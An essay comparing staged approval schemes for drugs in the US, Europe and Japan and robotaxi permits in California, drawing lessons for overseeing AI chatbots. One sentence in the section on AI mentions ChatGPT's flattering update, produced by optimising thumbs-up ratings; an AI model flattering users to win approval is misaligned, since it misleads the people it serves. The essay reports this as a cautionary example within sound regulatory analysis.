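The best argument for accelerated approval is that some of the drugs worked, and people with fatal diseases could not have waited for them. The programme sped up the approval of early HIV drugs and of imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck credits it with making the cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. Outside cancer, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* estimates that the programme saved about 4.5 years.

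In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients received cancer drugs during the period of early access, through 90 approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. Using survival data from the trials, they modelled how much longer these patients lived than they would have on existing treatments, and estimated a total gain of about 76,000 years of life, or an average of five months per patient.

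The gains were uneven. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the extra years of life. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug that had been shown to lengthen life, and 17% received one whose approval was later withdrawn. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

These results make Liu and colleagues' 43% look less damning. If a few drugs produce most of the benefit, it makes sense to admit many candidates and accept that a good number will fail, provided that the FDA can't tell in advance which drugs those few will be and that it removes the failures promptly. But the FDA can tell to some extent. Tibau and colleagues found that a larger benefit in the first trial and the absence of a boxed warning were associated with faster confirmation, and people interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues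 considered a large effect on the surrogate a good sign.

The record on withdrawals has improved. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and 25 from then until early 2026. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period they studied. Part of that fall is an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by the time of their study. The rise in the number of withdrawals doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests improvement.

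It is less clear whether effective drugs now convert to regular approval sooner. Liu and colleagues found that the time to conversion had risen from 1.6 to 3.6 years. An analysis of a longer period, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, found that it had fallen from an average of 4.3 years before 2014 to 2.3 years since.

### The reform of 2022 and its effects so far

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies have to report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals. These powers are mostly optional, as NPR's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023) pointed out, so their effect depends on whether the agency uses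 them.

The first signs were good. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that, of 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023, all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had a confirmatory study under way or completed. In Tibau and colleagues' older sample, 21 of 102 trials had not started at approval. When the maker of Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, contested its withdrawal, the FDA finished the process in seven months, compared with 30 months for Makena.

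In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA said it would count a confirmatory trial as "under way" only if it had begun enrolling patients, was making progress and had a realistic completion date. The FDA allows exceptions, and that September it made one for Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 Americans. The agency approved the drug although the confirmatory trial was not due to begin enrolling patients until early 2026. The company had planned to pay for the trial with money it would receive only after approval.

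Confirmatory trials still run late. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (Dardouri and DiStefano, 2026) found 24 overdue requirements for confirmatory studies at the start of 2026. The median delay was about 4.6 months, and seven were more than a year late. The inspector general found 35 drugs with late trials in 2022, but the comparison is rough because one count is of requirements and the other is of drugs.

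On 30 September 2026 the FDA withdrew another accelerated approval, for the use of Zepzelca in patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the confirmatory trial had failed to show longer survival. The drug remains on sale for another use, which the FDA approved in 2025.

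It is too early to judge the reform. Companies that received accelerated approvals from 2021 to 2025 expect to take almost four years on average to finish their trials, so most drugs approved under the new rules do not yet have final results.

The reform also covers only accelerated approval, and companies have other ways to sell a drug on incomplete evidence. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025. Just over a quarter were accelerated. Most were regular approvals for new uses of existing drugs, based on surrogate measures, and the researchers complained that this "removes the safety net of confirmatory trials". The share of approvals based on tumour shrinkage rose from 10% in the first five years to 43% in the last five. The trend began long before 2022, so the reform didn't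 cause it. But stricter conditions on accelerated approval will achieve less if the FDA grants the same drugs regular approval.

Even when the FDA requires a study after a regular approval, it may not get one. In 2021, it approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, and required a long safety study. By the autumn of 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. Ordinary use revealed the harm through individual cases, but the study that would have shown how common it was remained unfinished.

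### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI companies is to start the study before the product goes on sale, while people without access are still easy to find. Recruitment is a smaller problem for short experiments like the Turkish one, since a student who uses a chatbot at home can still go without one for a single class. Finding a comparison group would be much harder for a study of how years of use affect learning or loneliness.

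The thumbs-up ratings that helped produce ChatGPT's flattering update were also a surrogate measure, but a drug company in OpenAI's position would still have had to give a regulator evidence about the outcome itself.

The FDA can also hold a drug at one stage without a rival selling an unrestricted copy in the same market. When it withdrew its approval of Makena, it announced that the generic versions lost theirs the same day. Nobody has this power over AI models. Anthropic, for example, could restrict Mythos but had no control over GLM-5.3.

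The biggest difference from AI is that a drug stays the same while researchers study it. Someone who takes Folotyn in 2030 will take the same compound that the FDA approved in 2009, so doctors can use even a very late trial to decide whether to prescribe it. If OpenAI had begun a confirmatory trial of ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022 and the trial had taken 3.1 years (the median time to conversion that Tibau and colleagues found), the results would have arrived around the start of 2026. By then OpenAI had made GPT-4o the default model, replaced it with GPT-5 and updated GPT-5.

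The results would still have been useful if they held for the newer models, but experience in medicine gives little reason to assume they would. Companies have run large trials of eight antibodies that clear amyloid plaque, and only two showed any sign of slowing patients' decline. The FDA can require a separate trial for each drug because each stays in use for years. An AI company that replaces its models every few months would have to run shorter studies or investigate questions whose answers change more slowly than the models do, such as whether students learn more from hints than from complete solutions.

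## Adaptive licensing in Europe and time-limited approval in Japan

American accelerated approval has only two steps: a drug goes on sale early, and regulators judge it later. In *Adaptive licensing* (2012), Hans-Georg Eichler, the senior medical officer of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and his colleagues proposed a more gradual method. They wrote that ordinary licensing treats a drug as experimental until approval and as fully vetted afterwards. They wanted regulators to acknowledge the remaining uncertainty and reduce it through repeated rounds of gathering data and reviewing the licence.

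*Hurdles and delays in access to anti-cancer drugs in Europe* explains that under adaptive licensing, the regulator would first license a drug for a small group of patients, then widen or narrow the licence as evidence came in. The first group would be the patients likely to benefit most, because they have the best reason to accept a drug whose effects are uncertain, and a large benefit can be detected in a smaller, faster trial. But a drug that helps the sickest patients may do little for milder cases, so each wider licence needs its own evidence.

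### The European pilot

In March 2014, EMA began testing the idea on medicines still in development, calling it "adaptive pathways". Companies had to propose a staggered series of approvals and a binding plan for collecting evidence after the first approval. They also had to involve the bodies that advise health services on whether a drug is worth paying for.

EMA's summary of the results, *Adaptive pathways*, reports that the agency received 62 applications and chose 18 for detailed meetings. Six of those received joint advice from EMA and the assessment bodies, and one received ordinary scientific advice. EMA considered most of the proposals unsuitable and told the companies to develop their drugs in the traditional way.

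The agency said the pilot had shown that regulators, assessment bodies and patients could agree on a plan in advance. The pilot ended before any of the drugs had reached the market, so it could not test whether such plans worked.

Most of the plans were poor. Companies were supposed to explain how they would use "real-world data", meaning information from ordinary care such as health records, patient registries and insurance claims. According to EMA's final report, quoted by the German assessment body IQWiG (2016), most plans were vague about the purpose of these data. They gave too little practical detail to show how the company would learn more about a drug's safety, and even less about how it would confirm that the drug worked. They also contained no critical discussion of bias.

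Prescrire's *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016), a joint statement by three groups critical of the scheme, highlights other admissions in EMA's report. Some proposals had stopped because more detailed advice "cast doubt on the feasibility and methodological robustness" of the plans. The joint meetings had strained staff at EMA and the assessment bodies, and few companies had said much about pricing.

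IQWiG complained that EMA had published no details of the seven products that went furthest, or of the methods their makers proposed. EMA cited commercial confidentiality. Without those details, other companies and researchers could learn little from the failed plans. The findings did not slow the programme. Pink Sheet's *EMA Defends Adaptive Pathways Against Fresh Attack Following Pilot Report* says the agency dismissed a call to stop taking applications until it had better evidence on how to use real-world data.

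### The case against adaptive pathways

Two weeks after the final report came out, Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) argued in *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation*, published in the medical journal BMJ, that the scheme would move much of the burden of proof to after a drug went on sale. Nearly half of the drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials fail in the large trials that follow, mostly because they prove unsafe or ineffective. Licensing drugs after mid-stage trials would therefore give patients about an even chance of getting one that was unsafe, ineffective or both.

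Davis and colleagues also doubted that data from ordinary care could supply the missing proof. Doctors choose who gets a new drug, so the patients who take it differ from those who don't, and researchers can mistake that difference for an effect of the drug. The EMA approved the diabetes drug pioglitazone in 2000. By 2016, more than a dozen observational studies had reached conflicting conclusions on whether it caused bladder cancer. Davis and colleagues added that a company can dispute an unwelcome result on the grounds that observational data are unreliable.

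Their other main objection was that withdrawal would be impractical. Once people regard a drug as a breakthrough, a regulator may struggle to confine it to a small group or withdraw it. Doctors have often kept prescribing drugs despite repeated official warnings.

EMA had already answered most of these points in June, in a reply to a letter that four of the five BMJ authors had signed. The reply, *Adaptive pathways* (2016), which Eichler co-signed, said that the standard for a first licence would not change and that the agency aimed to "pick the winners". It accepted that doctors had not always heeded warnings, but cited two recent cases in which restrictions had worked. Davis and colleagues thought the surveys behind those cases were rather small. EMA also pointed out that randomised trials, like observational studies, had produced contradictory results, though it agreed that conclusions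 from observational data might need more caution.

The agency relied mostly on the law, because a company's research plan would become a legal obligation once its drug was licensed. An EMA-led study in 2011 had found that companies generally complied very well. Davis and colleagues cited a newer evaluation of conditionally approved drugs, in which half of the required studies finished only after substantial delays.

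The critics had the stronger argument. As EMA itself noted, the obligation binds only the company. It can't make a doctor stop prescribing the drug or a patient join a study. And a company can carry out a vague plan in full without finding out whether its drug works.

### Europe's conditional authorisations

Since 2006, Europe has also had a simpler staged licence, called conditional marketing authorisation. It covers medicines for serious or rare diseases and for emergencies, when the benefit of having the medicine immediately outweighs the risk of incomplete data. The company must then complete specified studies. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues, 2024) counts 89 of these authorisations up to the end of 2023, 42 of them in the last four years of that period.

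Conversion to a standard licence has been slow. *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval or Conditional Marketing Authorization* reports that 21 of the 58 medicines authorised this way from 2007 to 2021 had converted by December 2021. That understates the share that will eventually convert, since the newest medicines had had little time to do so.

Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed 26 conditionally approved cancer medicines. The evidence at approval was limited. Of the 28 main studies, 26 had no comparison group, all relied on surrogate measures, and the typical study measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients. By the end of March 2025, ten of the medicines had converted to full approval, 14 were still conditional and two had left the market. The median time to conversion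 or leaving the market was about four and a half years.

Late studies explain only some of the long waits, because many were planned from the start. Four of the 14 medicines that were still conditional had passed the final deadline set at approval, one of them by three years. The other ten had not yet reached their deadlines, because regulators had allowed some companies more than seven years.

A conversion doesn't always mean that the early evidence held up, either. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues count the ovarian cancer drug rucaparib as converted in November 2022, but Maksimova and colleagues list it among the drugs that lost a use. Rucaparib had received its conditional licence for treating women who had already had at least two rounds of chemotherapy, and this was the use it lost.

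Complete removals are rare. Regulators revoked the licence for olaratumab, a soft tissue sarcoma drug, after less than three years, and refused to renew the licence for belantamab mafodotin, a multiple myeloma drug, after less than four. In October 2024, the licence for pralsetinib, a lung cancer drug, was withdrawn at its maker's request. Regulators removed one of vandetanib's uses in thyroid cancer only after 11 years. Ataluren, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, had been on a conditional licence for ten years when Maksimova and colleagues wrote in June 2024. Citeline's *Lebrikizumab Among Nine Drugs To Get EMA Nod* reports that EMA had recommended against renewing the licence, but the decision was still under discussion.

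All of these licences had an expiry date, because a conditional authorisation lasts one year at a time. The company reports each year on the progress of its studies, and regulators can renew the licence if the benefits still seem to outweigh the risks. A drug with an unfinished study can pass this test every year, so in practice renewal is the default.

### Japan's time limit

Japan's time-limited approval scheme for regenerative medicine, which covers treatments made from living cells or genes, began in 2014. Under the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024), a company can sell a product for up to seven years if trials have confirmed its safety and allow regulators to predict that it works. Before that period ends, the company must apply again with better evidence. The approval lapses if that evidence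 doesn't confirm that the product works.

The ministry justifies the low initial standard on the grounds that cells vary from one donor to the next and change again in the laboratory, and that many of the diseases are rare, so a large trial could take years. The guidance's example of how many patients a company might need to "predict" a benefit uses a 10% significance level instead of the customary 5%. At 10%, an ineffective product would appear to work about one time in 20, instead of one in 40.

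### HeartSheet

HeartSheet, made by the Japanese company Terumo, was a treatment for severe heart failure. Doctors took muscle from the patient's thigh, a factory grew cells from it, and surgeons opened the chest and laid five thin sheets of the cells on the heart. Japan gave it a five-year conditional approval in September 2015.

Terumo had to track every patient who received the treatment and compare them with similar patients who had not. It started in May 2016, but hospitals took longer than expected to sign contracts. In January 2019, regulators moved the approval's expiry date back by three years because Terumo could not recruit enough patients in time.

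The results appear in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024), which includes a review by Japan's medicines agency, the PMDA. The study compared 49 HeartSheet patients with 102 patients on conventional treatment. It did not assign patients to the groups at random, and the HeartSheet patients were on average ten years younger. To correct for such differences, Terumo's analysts used characteristics such as age, sex and blood tests to estimate how likely each patient was to be in the HeartSheet group, known as a propensity score. They then weighted the patients so that the two groups looked alike.

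| | HeartSheet | Conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 60.8 | 70.6 |
| Deaths from any cause, unadjusted | 20.4% | 28.4% |
| Deaths from any cause, adjusted | 26.1% | 21.6% |

The adjustment turned an apparent advantage into a disadvantage. Davis and colleagues had warned about this problem. Weighting corrects it only partly, because it can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

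After adjustment, HeartSheet patients died of heart-related causes, the study's main measure, at 1.9 times the rate of the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 4.4, so the data were compatible with a death rate anywhere from one-fifth lower to more than four times higher. The study did not show a benefit or rule one out.

The study was never likely to detect a moderate effect. Terumo had calculated that it needed 49 patients per group, assuming that HeartSheet would raise the share of patients who avoided heart-related death for two years from 75% to 95%. That means preventing four out of five of these deaths. Halving them would be a remarkable result for a heart failure treatment, but by the same method, a study of that size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The larger comparison group that Terumo recruited raised the chance to a little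 under one in two, at best.

Terumo argued that other results showed a benefit. Before treatment, doctors placed nearly all patients in both groups in the two most severe classes of heart failure. A year later, 26% of HeartSheet patients were still in those classes, compared with 65% of the comparison group. But the doctors knew who had had the operation, and specialists who measured the hearts from scans found no greater improvement with HeartSheet. Walking tests might have helped settle the matter, but they were optional. Only one patient in the comparison group took one at the start, compared with 25 HeartSheet patients.

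The PMDA accepted this design in 2015 and confirmed in 2024 that Terumo had followed it. The ministry's advisers concluded in July 2024 that HeartSheet should not receive full approval. Pharma Japan's *HeartSheet’s Conditional Approval to Be Withdrawn as Early as August* (2024) predicted that the ministry would end the conditional approval within weeks.

### Collategene and the products that followed

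Collategene, a gene therapy for severe blood vessel disease in the limbs, received conditional approval in March 2019. Its maker, AnGes, applied for full approval in May 2023, according to Pharma Japan's *AnGes Seeks Full Approval for Gene Therapy Collategene in Japan* (2023). In June 2024, AnGes stopped sales and withdrew the application. Citeline's *AnGes To Withdraw, Refile HGF Gene Therapy In Japan* describes years of difficulty in clinical trials and says the company planned to apply again.

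The conditional approval has since expired. HeartSheet's refusal at least came with a detailed public account of the evidence, whereas AnGes withdrew its application before regulators had ruled on whether Collategene worked. An expiry date can therefore remove a product without establishing whether it works, which the early approval was supposed to do.

These were two of the first four products approved under the scheme. In October 2026, a panel backed full approval for a third, Stemirac, a stem cell treatment for spinal cord injury. Pharma Japan described it as close to becoming the first regenerative product to move from time-limited to full approval, 12 years after the scheme began.

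Japan has continued to use the scheme. On 31 July 2024, a week after the decision on HeartSheet, it conditionally approved Akuugo, a stem cell product that surgeons implant in the brain, according to the PMDA's *List of Approved Regenerative Medical Products*. In May 2025 it conditionally approved Elevidys, the gene therapy that had missed its main goal in an American trial. The Nation Thailand's *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell-Based Products* reports two more approvals in 2026, for treatments made from reprogrammed adult cells.

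The government has changed how it prices conditionally approved regenerative products, though. In November 2025 the council that advises on medical prices backed halving their profit allowance, and Pharma Japan reported new pricing rules in January 2026, starting with Elevidys. Lowering the profit on a conditional product reduces what a company gains by delaying its study.

### What an expiry date changes

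Expiry matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for HeartSheet. In the United States, the FDA has to justify removing a drug, and Makena stayed on sale for more than three years after its failed trial. With HeartSheet, the burden was on Terumo to show that the product should stay on the market. It applied in September 2023 and was turned down ten months later, although its study had not ruled out a benefit. With the same inconclusive result, a product would probably have stayed on the market much longer if the regulator had to justify removing it.

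This is an advantage if most of the doubtful products don't work, but patients will also lose some good ones. In a study as weak as Terumo's, a treatment that halved the death rate would have failed more often than it passed.

A deadline gives the company a reason to finish its study, but the quality of the result depends mostly on choices made years before the deadline. In its 2024 guidance, the ministry tells companies to consider sample size, the number of hospitals, objective measures, randomisation, blinding and the choice of comparison group. HeartSheet's study had an objective main measure, which independent doctors assessed, but it was not randomised or blinded. The guidance is not binding, so a company could still propose a similar study, and the PMDA would have to decide whether to accept it.

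Shorter deadlines could even make the data worse. Maksimova and colleagues warn that, especially for rare diseases, such deadlines could lead to effective treatments being withdrawn too soon or push companies towards surrogate measures that produce faster results.

HeartSheet was also easy to remove. Terumo had enrolled only 67 patients, and the treatment was a single operation, so nobody had to stop an ongoing treatment. Patients on a long-term drug may be convinced that it is helping them, whatever the average result, and Maksimova and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to phase such drugs out gradually. Japan extended HeartSheet's deadline by three years solely because recruitment was slow. It would face far more pressure to extend the deadline for a product that thousands of people relied on every day.

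## Robotaxi permits in California

Self-driving cars run on AI, and since 2014 California's regulators, rather than developers, have decided when each company may move to the next stage. They suspended one robotaxi company 22 days after a single collision, whereas Japan took almost nine years to decide that HeartSheet did not qualify for full approval.

### Two agencies and three steps

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may put self-driving cars on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in them. According to the CPUC, a company needs the DMV permit first.

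| Step | Person at the wheel | Paying passengers | Open since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Yes | No | September 2014 |
| Driverless testing | No | No | April 2018 |
| Paid driverless service, called deployment | No | Yes | November 2020 |

CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 50 manufacturers already had permits to test with a driver when the DMV adopted its driverless rules. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has its own pilot programmes, in which companies carry passengers for free. In November 2020, it announced deployment programmes, which allow fares (CPUC, 2020). According to the CPUC, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received the first driverless pilot permit in June 2021 and the first driverless deployment permit a year later.

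A permit also limits where and when the cars may drive. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, says a driverless permit covers one designated area and the conditions the operator has identified. According to Mondaq, when the commission first allowed paid rides with a safety driver, it barred both Cruise and Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, from driving in heavy fog or heavy rain.

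For years the DMV set no fixed testing distance for each phase. Rules from April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for ordinary cars, plus a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

Fifty thousand miles is far too few to measure safety. By the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would average 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A car five times as dangerous would have a 39% chance of finishing the phase without one. The testing phases can expose gross faults, but only a much larger service can produce a reliable crash rate.

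### What companies had to report

California's reporting rules at first became weaker just as robotaxis became more common. According to SFMTA, companies with a testing permit had to report every crash and every disengagement (when a car leaves automated mode) to the DMV, but companies with a deployment permit didn't have to report either.

In its 2020 proposal, the CPUC asked paid services for quarterly reports on pick-up and drop-off locations, accessible rides, service to disadvantaged communities, fuel type and miles travelled. Officials could use these data to see who was getting rides, but not to judge whether the rides were safe.

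The federal government filled much of the gap in 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order on crash reporting. According to Mondaq, the order applies if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Driverless car companies originally had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. NHTSA has since relaxed the order. Under a notice in the Federal Register, companies have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report others monthly, and a damage threshold now applies to the less severe ones.

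The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so crash reports alone cannot show which company is safer. Ten crashes would be alarming over 100,000 miles but excellent over 100 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files under the order, but because the mileage is missing, it compares only the mix of crash types, not crash rates. Anyone who wanted a crash rate for California had to combine NHTSA's crash reports with the commission's mileage data.

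### Cruise, from expansion to closure

On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected. The fire department had recorded robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews more than 50 times that year, and its chief said the cars weren't ready. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV investigated and had Cruise halve its fleet in the meantime.

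On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the software had not recognised what kind of collision this was.

Cruise showed the DMV a video the next day. According to the DMV, the footage ended when the car first stopped, and officials learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging.

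The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension in effect returned it to the first stage of the permit process. Two days later, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in other states too. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month.

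The DMV acted quickly once it had the facts, but it depended on Cruise for the most important evidence and learned everything that had happened only because another agency knew more.

One collision, however terrible, is also weak evidence of how safe a fleet is. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) provides better evidence by combining the commission's mileage data with crash reports for San Francisco. Cruise's cars crashed significantly more often per mile than human ride-hail drivers over roughly 750,000 driverless miles, while Waymo's crashed less often than those drivers over about a million miles. The paper came out in March, five months after the suspension, but it relied largely on reports that companies had already filed with regulators. An agency with both the mileage data and the crash reports could have made the same comparison.

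### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo's researchers have published a series of peer-reviewed papers comparing its driverless cars with human drivers. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, they found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury. A 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into 11 types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

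Waymo now applies the same method to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026. It starts with police records of crashes by human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, then raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of those crashes. The result is the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

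| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This probably explains why the improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions, since even a carefully driven car often can't avoid being hit from behind.

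Overall, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes, or about 183 compared with an expected 1,024. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. The correction for unreported crashes matters more than chance, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the figures imply 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Because 3 is a small number, the 95% interval for that reduction is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

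The best independent check on Waymo's safety figures is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS reviewed the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

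The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, though Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that inconsistencies in what counts as a police-reportable crash may explain some of the difference. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

### Objections to the benchmark

Streetsblog USA also called the human benchmark far too low. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and a city might reasonably expect more from a commercial fleet. Waymo responds that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate. The average is less suitable for deciding how safe a company should have to be, but it is still the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. If they mostly replace professional drivers, the benefit could be smaller.

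A robotaxi with nobody inside exposes fewer people to injury, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This effect could be sizeable, since nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But empty seats cannot explain why crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%.

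The Inquirer also cautions that, during the period IIHS studied, Waymo did not offer driverless service on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The findings therefore apply only to city streets.

### Freeways and school buses

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its published evidence from surface streets could not show how the cars would handle a closed lane at freeway speed, which they turned out to handle badly. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and then told NHTSA about more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed construction zones. It resumed the rides later in the year.

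On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) says the restriction covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated but also stopped freeway rides in every other state.

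Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before returning to California freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car. At the end of the month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

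NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier repair worked. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. Waymo finished updating its software to fix the problem on 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The growing fleet could account for some of them. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate.

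These faults do not show up in a crash rate unless someone gets hit. Waymo can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly pass stopped school buses.

### Why regulators could learn and act

Robotaxis usually make their mistakes on public streets, where bystanders often film them. Video contributed a lot to both the Atlanta inquiry and the attention to the police incident on Interstate 280. Nobody outside OpenAI could have observed a user's private conversations with ChatGPT in this way. Regulators can also count miles to tell a dangerous fleet from a large one, and compare the fleet's record with a century of human driving. Nobody has comparable records of how many students learned badly, or how many lonely people got worse, before chatbots.

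The DMV can also withdraw permission without depriving many people of something they can't replace. Waymo's service is well established, with 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 by Hubbard's count. But passengers who lose access to robotaxis can call another taxi, whereas users who missed GPT-4o often felt that nothing could replace it. And because permits specify roads and conditions, the DMV could withdraw permission for freeways and leave the rest of Waymo's service running, which made acting quickly much less disruptive.

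### Fire crews and the city's lack of a veto

The reporting rules were poor at catching harm without a collision. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station and delays an engine may cause a death elsewhere without hitting anything. Neither the federal order nor California's early deployment reports required the company to disclose such an event. San Francisco knew about the problem mainly because its firefighters wrote their own reports.

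The commission changed this in 2024, after Cruise's suspension. Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* reports that operators must now disclose stoppages and citations as well as collisions, and must send collision reports to both the commission and NHTSA within one day. The commission did adapt, but more than a year after the fire department complained.

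Some failures also appear only when there are many cars, so the crash rate per mile in a small trial can't be used to predict them. During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped at intersections. A dozen stopped cars are a nuisance, but hundreds stopping at once for the same reason can block emergency vehicles.

Cities also had little power over the expansion. The two state agencies issue the permits, and San Francisco could only comment. In SFMTA's letter responding to the commission's 2020 proposal, the city welcomed a requirement that companies serve their applications on all parties and obtain the commission's approval. This gave the city notice and a chance to object. It objected in 2023, but the commission overruled the people with the best evidence on blocked fire engines.

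## Government pilot programmes and who is chosen for them

California's regulators were judging somebody else's product when they let robotaxis expand. Governments also pilot their own policies on a small scale before adopting them nationally, and the officials who run these pilots often want the policies to succeed.

### Two purposes of a pilot

A pilot runs a policy in a few places for a limited time. In 2003 Britain's Cabinet Office defined a pilot as a rigorous early evaluation, done while officials could still change the policy in response. But its report found that by this definition "many pilots aren't pilots!", because nobody had evaluated them properly.

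In *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015) distinguish piloting to find out whether a policy works from piloting to get it adopted. In the second kind, officials use the test sites to start carrying out the policy and use the evaluation to win over sceptics. The study covered three English health and social care programmes and drew on 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. All three programmes had independent academic evaluators, which many pilots lack.

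The Individual Budgets pilots, which began in 2006, gave people who needed social care money to buy their own services in place of those the local council provided. Researchers in 13 local authorities randomly assigned people to receive a budget or the usual services. The trial was supposed to inform the decision on whether to adopt individual budgets nationally, but less than a year into the programme a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that they would soon become national policy. The trial continued, and local staff had to prepare to offer budgets to everyone while explaining to people in the control group why they couldn't have one yet.

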